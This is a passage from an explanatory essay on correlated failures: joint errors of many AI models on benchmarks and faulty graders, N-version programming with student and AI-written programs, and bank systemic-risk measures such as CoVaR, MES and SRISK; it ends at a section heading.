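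The other tests went wrong in different ways. Chen had tried to prevent this kind of fault in the programming problems by keeping only those for which a known correct solution passed the grader. But some problems have several correct outputs, and a grader that checks for only one rejects the rest. Once Chen added checkers for these problems, at least one model solved each of them.

Most of the ten science questions could not be answered without their options. For instance, a question that asks which of four statements is true makes no sense without the statements. Chen screened the questions for this problem and kept 54. At least one model answers each of these correctly if a majority of the judges decides, but every model fails four of them if all five judges must accept an answer. In June Chen had cited the strong agreement between the judges as a sign of reliable grading, but judges can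 easily agree that an answer doesn't match the reference when the question makes no sense.

The single remaining case, on MMLU-Pro, is also doubtful, since people who rated the question without seeing the results found it ambiguous.

The grading faults affected many questions besides the 17. Correcting them raised the best single model's score on MATH-500 from 83.6% to 98.8%, and its wrong answers fell from 54 to 4. Most of the false errors must therefore have been on questions that some other model passed. The false errors also distorted the pairwise correlations, so the predictions of 2.1% to 2.6% can't be compared with the corrected count of zero unless the copulas are refitted to the corrected grades.

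We should expect faults like these to be concentrated among the joint failures. In a large group, some model usually gets even a hard question right, but every model fails a broken question every time. As the group grows, broken questions are therefore likely to make up a larger share of the questions that all the models fail. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) encountered similar faults while collecting competition problems that open-weight models were unlikely to solve even in 1,024 attempts, and had to repair several in the automatic answer checking.

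Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* divides flawed test questions into ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and grading faults, such as a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". The 2025 paper of the same name notes that grading faults take the most work to find, because a reviewer has to read the models' answers as well as the question and the key. This would have been little work for Chen's 17 questions, though it is a lot for a whole test.

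### A study in which the Gaussian copula fits

A few months before Chen's paper, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the Gaussian copula in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*. They turned each of 4,183 medical exam questions into two yes-or-no questions, one proposing the correct answer and one proposing a randomly chosen wrong answer. Twelve models answered all 8,366. The average correlation between pairs of models, estimated by the tetrachoric method, was 0.55. It was about 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same family and about 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different families.

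To test the fit, they generated artificial errors from the copula and compared the simulated and real distributions of how many of the twelve models were wrong at once. The two matched closely, including where nine or more models failed. This is a fairer test than comparing pairs of models, because the fitting already makes the pairs agree.

They also used the copula to show that adding models stops helping at some point. Suppose a very large group of equally accurate models votes on a yes-or-no question. As in Vasicek's large pool of loans, the share that fail depends only on the shared factor, and the vote goes wrong if that share exceeds one half. For models with error rate ε and correlation ρ, this happens with probability

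Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

With an error rate of 25% and a correlation of 0.55, the formula gives an error rate of 18% for the combined vote, however many models vote. Turkmen and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers can do better under the same assumptions. Their data roughly fit the formula. On the medical questions, the most accurate model was wrong about 17% of the time, and their best group of five was wrong 16.3% of the time. On film reviews, where the average correlation was 0.90, voting could help even less.

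Chen objected in June that a Gaussian copula cannot represent a common shock, and that real data contained one. The audit removed the second part of that objection. The medical test showed no sign of a shock, and it was much less exposed to the faults that misled Chen because a program can easily grade yes-or-no answers.

Even so, the medical data provide little evidence about rare joint failures. The models were wrong between 17% and 34% of the time, so the comparison mostly tests how ordinary errors cluster. In a one-factor model with the average values above, all twelve models fail on about 1.6% of questions. A common shock on another 1% would add roughly 80 joint failures among the 8,366 questions, which would be hard to see on a bar chart of the whole distribution. Fitting the copula would also hide part of this increase, because the shock would raise the estimated correlations.

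The two studies also set different limits on how accurate a group of models can be. Turkmen and colleagues derive an error floor for a rule that uses only the models' answers. Chen's limit applies even to a perfect selector, which always picks a right answer if any model gives one. Under the Gaussian copula, the first limit stays at 18% in the example as the group grows, while the second falls towards zero. On a hard question, 60% of the models may be wrong, which is enough to make a vote fail but leaves the selector plenty of right answers to choose from.

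On the multiple-choice science questions in June, the best model scored 84.6%, while a perfect selector would have scored 100%. In a separate trial with 15 models, Chen tried four ways of choosing a model for each question, and none reliably beat always using the best model. One, a language model given a description of each candidate's strengths, sent every question to the same model. The trial's exact scores deserve caution because some of its questions came from MATH-500, but a low all-fail rate is clearly not enough to make a group of models reliable.

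### Do better models fail together more?

If more accurate models make more similar mistakes, the corrected count might be falsely reassuring about the future. Kim and colleagues provide the main evidence that they do. They measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

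In a regression, two models on the first leaderboard that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often than an average pair. Sharing a developer added only 2 points. On the second leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, sharing a developer added nearly 7, and sharing an architecture added a further 8.

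This measure compares the wrong answers two models choose when both fail. It doesn't give the chance that both fail, which usually falls as models improve. Two strong models may choose the same wrong answer nearly every time they both fail, yet fail together on far fewer questions than two weak ones. The measure also covers only pairs of models, not larger groups.

Chen's audit suggests that faulty answer keys could also explain part of the pattern Kim and colleagues found. If a key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. Strong models make few real errors, so these false errors make up a larger share of their total. Only checking the questions that strong models were jointly marked wrong on would show how much of the pattern comes from faulty keys.

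A newer study makes it less likely that this is the full explanation. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions, and sampled five answers per question from each model. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were, and subtracted the agreement this would produce. The correction should also remove some of the effect of a wrong answer key, because the true answer then looks like a popular error. Agreement stayed above chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, it averaged 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.09 for the pairs with the least similar. They measured similarity by how well a file compressor could use one model's text to shorten the other's.

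### What the corrected count leaves open

The 67 models had no joint failures partly because there are so many of them. Adding a model can never raise the all-fail rate, because one correct answer is enough to prevent a joint failure. Chen's pool includes ten Qwen models and eight from OpenAI, along with very small models that few people would use for hard mathematics. A company that relies on only the three best models faces an all-fail rate at least as high as the full pool's, and possibly much higher. Chen published the full table of which questions each model got right, so anyone can count the joint failures for a smaller group.

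The multiple-choice results are weaker still. Suppose 52 models all lack the knowledge to answer a question with four options, and each guesses independently. The chance that all of them guess wrong is 0.75⁵², or about 1 in 3 million, so the group would almost never show a joint failure. One would appear only if a tempting wrong answer attracted every model, and a single correct guess would hide it.

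MATH-500 has also become too easy. The best model scores 98.8%, so few questions are left that a good group of models could get wrong, and stronger models have come out since June. Testing current models would require harder questions, whose answer keys are also harder to check. The corrected result supports the modest conclusion that these 67 models did not share a blind spot on this kind of school-level mathematics often enough for 330 questions to reveal it.

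### How many questions a rare joint failure needs

Chen's intervals use the Clopper–Pearson method, which is based on the exact probabilities of a count. The lower end of a 95% interval is the event rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which a count at least as low would occur only 2.5% of the time. The usual normal approximation fails here because it gives a zero-width interval when there are no events.

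If n questions produce no joint failures, the upper end of the range is the rate β that solves (1 − β)ⁿ = 0.025. For 330 questions, this gives 1.1%. World A's all-fail rate of 1% is therefore just inside the range for the corrected data, even though those data contain no joint failures.

Many uses of AI would require a much lower rate, such as 1 in 10,000. The table shows roughly how many questions it takes to establish a rate that low.

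| Aim | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, if the test finds no joint failure | 30,000 |
| The same, if the test finds one | 47,000 |
| Estimate a true rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about a factor of two | 100,000 |
| Estimate it to within about 20% | 1,000,000 |

The first row assumes a one-sided test. The two-sided interval that Chen uses would need 37,000 questions. A group whose true joint-failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would get through 30,000 questions without a joint failure only 5% of the time, so the true rate has to be well below the target for a tester to have a good chance of proving that the group meets it. A group with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would pass about three times in four.

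Finding enough good questions would be harder than paying to run the models on them. Chen's runs of the large pool cost about $111 for several sets of questions, so 30,000 questions would probably cost thousands of dollars. One large public source is Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*, a table that records whether each of 71 models answered each of 13,868 multiple-choice questions correctly. It comes from the same leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, and anyone could use it to count the models' joint failures directly. Even a count of zero would only show that the joint failure rate was below about 2 in 10,000.

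Faulty questions are the bigger problem at this scale. In June, 16 of Chen's 330 questions were graded in a way that no answer could pass. If only 1 question in 1,000 were broken like this, a test of 30,000 would contain about 30 false joint failures, compared with 3 real ones if the true rate were 1 in 10,000. A reviewer can remove the false ones by reading the short list of questions that every model failed. A wrong answer marked correct is harder to catch, because it takes a real joint failure off that list and nobody has a reason to review the question. With 67 models, a grader that passes 1 wrong answer in 1,000 would hide about 6% of real joint failures.

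Testers can save effort by concentrating on questions that models are likely to get wrong. Kim, Gu and colleagues measured how often single models fail on school mathematics problems whose details can be varied. The failures were systematic, and sampling the failure-prone problems cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156. To do the same for joint failure, a tester would need to know in advance roughly which questions every model gets wrong. The questions that most models in a group already get wrong are a sensible place to start, provided that someone checks the answer key first.

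## Forty-eight AI-written programs for one specification

Reliability engineers, who work on things like aircraft controls and nuclear plants, usually study joint failure by looking for the fault behind it, as Chen did in the audit, rather than inferring one from the statistics alone. One of their main ideas for software is N-version programming, which dates from 1978. Several teams separately write the same program from one specification, every version runs on every input, and the system takes the majority answer. Swedish railways used a simple form of this for signalling, with two programs and a rule that the signals turn red if the programs disagree.

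The usual argument for the method assumes that the versions fail independently. If three versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000, independence implies that two or more fail together on about 3 inputs in a million.

### Twenty-seven student programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a large test of this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The decision depends on fifteen conditions, many of them geometric. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

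Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds its numbers. Students at one university made the same mistakes as students at the other. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately go wrong in the same places.

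### The same experiment with AI agents

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. The study combined 23 models, each running in one of five coding tools, with three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust), for 69 combinations. Each agent received the original specification and fifteen worked examples, with no hint about which algorithm to use. Twelve combinations delivered no program, five programs crashed, and four gave a wrong answer in the 200 acceptance tests. The other 48 programs then ran on the million random inputs.

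| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

The AI programs failed together 3.7 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. This ratio understates how strongly the failures are linked, because one very bad program failed on 10,469 inputs, and its chance overlaps with the others account for about 85 of the 115 joint failures expected under independence. Without that program, the expected number would fall to about 30, but at least 419 of the observed joint failures would remain.

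Most of the joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs used the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and can be much larger when they lie almost in a line. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5 and the circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program with this fault could wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

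The totals that Ron and colleagues published imply that two groups of programs account for all 429 joint failures. Eighteen of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and 16 of these failed on no others. Two more programs shared a different fault, which affected 10 inputs.

Changing the language did not help, since the same 419 joint failures appeared among the Pascal, the Python and the Rust programs. Changing the vendor did not help much either. Among the programs that passed the acceptance tests, all four tools other than OpenAI's Codex had some that failed.

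Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems right for a smaller fault, where the specification didn't say how to measure an angle and rounding made the choice matter. The circle mistake looks more like a geometry error, because the condition is fairly clear and 30 of the 48 programs got it right. Knight and Leveson reached a similar view of the shared faults in 1986.

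The study covers a single specification and one program per combination, so another run would probably give different counts. Shape of Code recalculated the results for each language and got slightly different figures but the same excess of joint failures.

### What a vote of three still gained

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. No group failed more than 419 times, and 11,844 groups (68%) never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

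Voting removed the errors that only one program made, but had little effect on the shared circle mistake. A group gets the 419 difficult inputs wrong whenever at least two of its members have this mistake. That happens in 5,406 groups, or 31%, while 37.5% of single programs have the mistake. Outvoting the one very bad program accounts for about four fifths of the drop in average failures. If failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on about 0.3 inputs per million, rather than 131.

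Larger groups would do better, but slowly. With five programs, the circle mistake has a majority in 27% of groups.

A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026), reached a less favourable result. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, independent failures would overlap on F₁F₂/T tests on average. On average, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than that on ordinary tests, and 72% did so on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest allowed size.

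A vote of three programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 90%, and a vote of five raised it to 91%. These gains were 43% and 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. Groups of programs from the same model achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. Mixing models helped more than mixing languages, and changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution.

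No pair of models did better than the best model alone. GPT-OSS solved 98% of the problems, and the best pair, which included it, solved 97%. Most of the twelve models were small or old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They used only overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and did not account for how the grid's values were arranged. A count of joint failures would miss much of this similarity, because the same flaw can make different programs fail on different inputs.

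### How varying difficulty produces joint failure

Both 2026 studies use a baseline in which every input is equally likely to make a given program fail. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores differences in difficulty between inputs, and their separate analysis of edge cases only partly corrects for it. Eckhardt and Lee had worked out how much these differences matter in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985).

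Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it, which one can think of as the input's difficulty. Now draw two programs at random, separately from each other. Three steps give the chance that both fail:

- On a particular input x, each program fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)².
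- Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is therefore the average of θ(x)², written E[θ²].
- The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term, the squared mean difficulty, is the chance of joint failure under independence. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is positive unless every input is equally difficult, and that is very unlikely for real software. When the variance is positive, two programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their programmers worked separately.

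Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under the other 60%. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The extra percentage point is the variance of the tails probability across the two conditions, 0.1².

Worlds A and B are both examples of this model if world A's common shock counts as a difficulty of 1. Difficulty has the same mean and the same variance, about 0.009, in both worlds, so pairs of systems fail together equally often in each.

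The formula also shows how programs with a low error rate can still be strongly dependent. In Ron and colleagues' programs, the average difficulty is 0.0004, but 419 inputs have a difficulty of at least 0.375. Those inputs alone would cause two randomly drawn programs to fail together on about 59 in every million inputs, compared with 0.15 if the programs failed independently.

If no input has a difficulty above one half, voting beats a single program on average, although the gain may be much smaller than it would be if programs failed independently. In a hypothetical case from Eckhardt and Lee, 99% of inputs cause no failures and 10% of programs fail on the hardest inputs. A designer would then need 17 versions to get the failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if the versions failed independently. On inputs with a difficulty above one half, adding versions makes the vote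 worse, because most of the added programs are also wrong.

The result is an average over programs drawn from one population. If the two programs come from different populations, such as two vendors' models, the covariance between the two sets of difficulties replaces the variance. The covariance would be small or negative if one vendor's models did badly where the other's did well. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any pair of models and achieved the largest share of the possible gain from a vote of three, 59%.

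Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the very low failure rates the most critical systems need. Chen faced an easier version of this problem with 330 questions.

### Common causes and the beta factor

Engineers also have a model for equipment that fails together. They call such an event a common-cause failure, and the simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model. The model splits each component's failure probability Q into two parts:

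Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The first part covers failures that affect only that component. The second covers failures from a common cause, which the model assumes will disable every component in the group. Suppose three backup pumps each fail 1% of the time and β is 10%. A common cause then disables all three 0.1% of the time. Separate failures of all three add less than one in a million, so a fourth pump would be almost useless. (Some AI papers, including Chen's, use β for the all-fail rate itself. Here it is the share of one component's failures that the whole group has in common.)

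This has the same structure as a common shock in finance, and world A is a beta-factor model with β = 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. The main difference is that traders inferred the dependence between borrowers from market prices, whereas nuclear engineers investigate each failure and record its cause. A handbook from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, draws on a database of 341 common-cause events between 1989 and 2021.

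The beta-factor model describes shared software faults poorly because it assumes that a common cause disables the whole group, while these faults disable only part of it. In 1986, about 16,500 inputs made at least one of the 27 programs fail. Of these inputs, 92% affected one program, 3% affected two, 2% affected three, and none affected more than eight. In 2026, the circle mistake affected only 18 of the 48 programs, so the all-fail rate was zero, as it was for the 67 language models after Chen's audit.

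The NRC's own models use the more detailed alpha-factor model, which estimates from past events how often a failure involves exactly one, two, three or more components. It could describe both experiments, but it needs many more records. The NRC says the beta factor may still be useful when data are scarce, as they are for most people who run AI systems.

Engineers also have to decide which components belong in a group. The NRC considers whether they share a design, a manufacturer, an environment or maintenance practices. It notes that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design, and the same caution applies to AI vendors. The NRC's models mostly limit groups to backup components within one system, partly because the data come in that form. The NRC found that only about 10% of recorded events involved similar components in different reactor units, so its earlier models,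 which had assumed equally strong links, overstated the risk of joint failures across units.

### "Excess" joint failure depends on the baseline

Researchers often report that AI systems fail or agree more than they should. That requires a baseline for how often they should, and Eckhardt and Lee's result shows that independence with equal difficulty is a poor one. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much the choice matters. They reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. (Nikhil Garg is a co-author of both papers.)

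The new baseline uses item response theory, a standard method for analysing exams. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the answers, and assumes that the models otherwise err independently. With this baseline, the excess correlation between models became much smaller, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

The measured correlation also depends on which models are included. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI models, the excess correlation almost disappeared, because the method treated any question that all of them missed as a hard one. The correlation between the OpenAI models reappeared as they added models from other developers, which got some of those questions right. Shared blind spots are therefore hardest to detect when every model in the sample has them. Tieman and Markou's correction for tempting wrong answers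 has the same weakness, since it would remove most of the effect of an error that nearly all their models had learned.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of joint failure. Such a baseline can sort questions into types by exactly which models fail on them. Within each type, every model either always fails or never does, so no correlation remains to explain. Ten models need at most 1,024 types. This baseline is useless in practice, but it shows that the data alone can't determine how much joint failure comes from question difficulty and how much from shared error.

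On the leaderboard of mostly open-weight models, they found that models clustered more by developer and model family than by skill in particular subjects, and took this as evidence of real similarity. On the other leaderboard, they could not tell whether the similarity was real. They recommend choosing baselines on theoretical grounds, trying several reasonable ones, and investigating when the answers differ.

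This weakens any claim that a copula or tail statistic shows a shared defect. A one-factor copula is itself a baseline, since its shared factor represents difficulty. If the copula predicts too few joint failures, difficulty does not vary as it assumes. A tail dependence coefficient, or a gap that widens with group size, may show that some questions make nearly every model fail. Neither can distinguish a defect in the models from a question that is very hard or impossible to answer.

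The two experiments with known causes show that inferring a shared defect from excess joint failures can err in both directions. Chen's faulty graders produced far more joint failures than any copula predicted, although the models shared no defect. In the experiment of Ron and colleagues, if the 419 inputs are treated as difficult, with a θ of at least 0.375, the joint failures match the prediction of Eckhardt and Lee's model. Yet eighteen programs shared a defect that a reader can find in their code.

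A direct count of joint failures needs no baseline, though it still depends on which inputs the test includes. The count may be enough for a company that wants to know how often its three models will all be wrong. The cause matters when the company decides how to reduce those failures, since replacing a supplier helps with a flaw in that supplier's model but not with an ambiguous instruction.

The best evidence about causes comes from removing a suspected fault and running the test again. Knight and Leveson corrected all 45 faults in their programs and added switches to turn each correction on or off. This is much harder to do inside a language model, because nobody can yet reliably find and switch off the source of a particular mistake.

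## CoVaR and other rankings of banks by their part in a crisis

An all-fail rate describes a whole group, so it can't show which member deserves the most attention. Bank supervisors faced this problem after 2008, when they wanted stricter rules for the banks whose trouble would do the most damage to the others. Value-at-risk did not identify these banks, because it measures the risk of one bank on its own. Economists developed measures that connect each bank's losses to the losses of the whole financial system, mostly using share prices. The best known is CoVaR, the value-at-risk of the system given that one bank is in distress.

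### One bank's bad week

Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, a paper they first circulated in 2008 and published in 2016, measure losses by the weekly fall in share prices. Let Xᵢ be the percentage loss on bank i's shares and Xₛ the loss on the shares of all financial firms together. At the 95% level, the bank's value-at-risk is the number VaRᵢ for which

P(Xᵢ ≤ VaRᵢ) = 0.95

and its CoVaR is the number for which

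P(Xₛ ≤ CoVaRᵢ, given Xᵢ = VaRᵢ) = 0.95

In a volatile market, CoVaR is high for every bank. To isolate what changes when a particular bank is in trouble, Adrian and Brunnermeier take that bank's CoVaR and subtract the CoVaR for a week in which it has its median loss. They call the difference ΔCoVaR. If the system's 95% value-at-risk is a 5% loss when the bank has its median loss and an 8% loss when the bank is in trouble, the bank's ΔCoVaR is 3 percentage points.

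A bank's "bad week" is a loss equal to its own value-at-risk, which is estimated from its history, so bad weeks are equally rare for every bank. A fixed loss, such as 10%, would be much rarer for a cautious bank than for a reckless one, and the cautious bank could look more dangerous simply because its bad weeks were more extreme. To compare banks of different sizes, Adrian and Brunnermeier multiply ΔCoVaR by the market value of each bank's shares.

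### Estimating it by quantile regression

A bank's loss almost never equals its value-at-risk exactly, so an analyst can't simply collect the weeks in which it did. Quantile regression gets around this by using every week. An ordinary regression draws a line through the average of the data. A quantile regression at the 95% level draws a line that about 95% of the points lie below. It does this by penalising errors unequally: a point above the line costs 19 times as much as a point the same distance below it. The calculation then takes four steps:

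- Fit the line Xₛ = a + b · Xᵢ at the 95% level, using all weeks.
- Find the bank's value-at-risk, which is the 95th percentile of its own losses.
- Read off the line at that loss: CoVaRᵢ = a + b · VaRᵢ.
- Subtract the line's value at the bank's median loss, which leaves ΔCoVaRᵢ = b · (VaRᵢ − medianᵢ).

If b is 0.3, the bank's value-at-risk is 10% and its median loss is zero, then ΔCoVaR is 3 percentage points. Adrian and Brunnermeier also let the results change over time by adding to the regression the previous week's market conditions, such as the volatility of share prices and the gap between interbank interest rates and the rate on Treasury bills.

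The method uses every week of data, but the estimate still depends mostly on the extreme weeks. Firms in the sample had 736 weeks of data on average, so the worst 1% was about seven weeks per firm.

### What ΔCoVaR measures if losses are normal

ΔCoVaR has a simple formula if the losses of the bank and the system are jointly normal. Suppose these losses have mean zero, standard deviations σᵢ and σₛ, and correlation ρ, and z is the standard normal quantile, which is 1.645 at the 95% level.

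- When the bank's loss is x, the system's loss is normal with mean ρ · σₛ · x / σᵢ and standard deviation σₛ · √(1 − ρ²).
- The bank's value-at-risk is z · σᵢ. With that as x, the mean of the system's loss becomes z · ρ · σₛ.
- The 95% level lies z standard deviations above the mean, so CoVaRᵢ = z · ρ · σₛ + z · σₛ · √(1 − ρ²).
- The bank's median loss is zero, so the CoVaR for an ordinary week is only the second term.

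Subtracting one from the other leaves

ΔCoVaRᵢ = z · ρ · σₛ

With a correlation of 0.5 and a system volatility of 3% a week, ΔCoVaR is about 2.5 points. Since z and σₛ are the same for every bank, ΔCoVaR ranks banks only by their correlation with the system if losses are normally distributed. It adds information beyond that correlation only to the extent that real losses depart from the normal distribution, as they do in a common shock.

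The formula no longer includes the bank's own volatility, so a very risky bank gets a low score if its losses have little to do with anyone else's. This is sensible, but it also gives banks a way to manipulate the measure.

### What Adrian and Brunnermeier found

The sample covered 1,823 listed American financial firms, including banks, broker-dealers, insurers and property companies, from 1971 to 2013. At the 99% level, the firms' value-at-risk averaged a weekly loss of 11.1%, and their ΔCoVaR averaged 1.2 points. The whole system's value-at-risk averaged 4.8%. In the market conditions of the system's worst weeks, the average ΔCoVaR rose to 3.4 points.

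Firms with a high value-at-risk did not generally have a high ΔCoVaR, so rules that limit each bank's own risk can miss the banks that matter most to the system. But for any single firm, the two measures rose and fell together over time.

ΔCoVaR tends to be low in booms, when risk is building up, which limits its use as a warning signal. Adrian and Brunnermeier therefore looked for traits that predict it. Firms that were larger, had more debt relative to equity, relied more on short-term borrowing or had had very high share valuations for several quarters tended to have a higher ΔCoVaR up to two years later. A forecast from these traits was relatively high during the credit boom of 2003–06, when ΔCoVaR itself was low. The forecast made at the end of 2006 accounted for 37% of the variation in ΔCoVaR across 378 bank holding companies at the height of the crisis. A similar forecast of value-at-risk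 accounted for 1%.

That is a strong result for a forecast made two years ahead, but the forecast was of ΔCoVaR itself. It shows that a bank's accounts can help predict its ΔCoVaR, but it doesn't show that banks with high scores caused the damage. Adrian and Brunnermeier say that ΔCoVaR does not identify causes. A bank can score highly because its troubles spread to others or because the same shock hits them all. They consider this useful for groups of small firms that hold similar assets, since such firms can bring down the system together even if no single one could.

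### Turning the condition around

CoVaR measures risk to the system when a particular bank is in distress. Adrian and Brunnermeier also define exposure ΔCoVaR, which measures how much a bank would lose in a crisis. When returns are normally distributed, it equals z · ρ · σᵢ, so unlike ΔCoVaR it depends on the bank's own volatility. Their example is a venture capital firm with very erratic returns. A financial crisis would probably hurt it badly, so its exposure ΔCoVaR is high, but its own distress is a very weak sign of trouble in the system, so its ΔCoVaR is low. A regulator who confused the two measures would restrain this firm even though it contributes little to systemic risk.

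Marginal expected shortfall, or MES, works in the same direction. It is a firm's average loss on the days when the market is in its worst 5%. It has a convenient property that CoVaR lacks. If wᵢ is firm i's share of the market, then

expected shortfall of the system = sum over all firms of wᵢ · MESᵢ

so the scores split the system's expected shortfall exactly among its members.

SRISK turns MES into an amount of money. It estimates how much capital a firm would lack after a severe crisis, usually a 40% fall in the market over six months. Let D be the firm's debts, W the market value of its shares, k the share of assets that it must fund with its own capital, and L the fraction of its share value that it would lose in the crisis. Then

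SRISK = k · (D + (1 − L) · W) − (1 − L) · W

or zero if this is negative. The first part is the capital that the firm would need and the second is the capital that it would have left. A bank with debts of $900 billion, shares worth $100 billion and a required ratio of 8% would have $50 billion of equity left if the crisis halved its share price. It would need 8% of $950 billion, or $76 billion, so its SRISK is $26 billion. Since crises of this size are rare, L is usually an extrapolation from milder days, 1 − exp(−18 · MES). A firm that loses 4% on bad days would lose 51% in the crisis by this formula.

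The bank measure closest to an all-fail rate is the joint probability of distress, which Miguel Segoviano and Charles Goodhart proposed in 2009. It is the chance that every bank in a group becomes distressed over the same period. Segoviano and Goodhart infer each bank's probability of distress from market prices, such as the cost of insuring its debt. They then adjust a starting guess for the joint distribution as little as possible to match those probabilities.

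As with copulas, many different joint probabilities fit the same individual failure probabilities, so the result depends heavily on the starting guess. Segoviano and Goodhart had little choice but to use one, because large banks almost never all fail together and the joint probability can't be estimated by counting past cases.

### Three measures, three lists of dangerous banks

MES, SRISK and ΔCoVaR often put different firms at the top of their rankings, which suggests that they do not all measure a firm's importance to the system. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures* (Benoit, Colletaz and colleagues, 2011) compared them on 94 large American financial firms from 2000 to 2010. On 46% of trading days, no firm was in the top ten of all three. On average, MES and ΔCoVaR shared about four of their top ten, MES and SRISK about two, and SRISK and ΔCoVaR only one. Each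 ranking changed little from day to day, so random noise does not explain the differences.

Benoit and colleagues found that each measure largely reproduces a simpler measure. Beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the market, explained 95% of the differences in MES between firms, and total debts explained 83% of the differences in SRISK. ΔCoVaR did not match any simple measure across firms, but for a single firm over time it was perfectly correlated with that firm's own value-at-risk, because the estimation method multiplies value-at-risk by a constant b.

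Some disagreement among the rankings is expected because MES measures how much a firm suffers in a crisis, ΔCoVaR how bad things look for the system when the firm is in trouble, and SRISK how much capital the firm would lack in a crisis. The overlap with simpler measures is a more serious problem. If MES ranks firms in nearly the same order as beta, a supervisor could use beta instead, without implying that it had measured something new.

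### Too few extreme days

*Taking the risk out of systemic risk measurement* (Guntay and Kupiec, 2014) calculated the measures for 3,518 American companies of all kinds, using daily returns from 2006 and 2007. Only 7 of the 50 companies with the largest ΔCoVaR were financial firms, and none of the 7 was important to the financial system. The company with the largest MES was China Precision Steel, which did most of its business in China. The MES list included several lenders that later failed or nearly failed, such as Countrywide and IndyMac, but none was among the largest institutions.

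These lists partly reflect how Guntay and Kupiec set up the test. They compared each company with an index that gives every company equal weight, which favours small firms, and they did not multiply the result by the company's size. Two years of daily data also contain only about five days in the worst 1%.

They then built a formal test of whether a company's score is too large to be consistent with jointly normal returns, which have no tail dependence. The CoVaR test picked out about 500 of the 3,518 companies and the MES test nearly 1,000, most of them outside finance in both cases. A later paper, *Testing for Systemic Risk Using Stock Returns* (Kupiec and Guntay, 2016), applied the tests to the 50 largest American financial institutions. The CoVaR test identified one as systemically important, and the MES test identified 27.

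Simulations suggested that neither result is strong evidence. The tests often missed real tail dependence, and the estimates became noisier as tail dependence grew stronger. The measures are therefore least precise in the situation economists designed them for. In separate work, Jon Danielsson and colleagues similarly concluded that estimation error alone can prevent supervisors from reliably identifying the riskiest banks.

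### How a bank could lower its score by taking more risk

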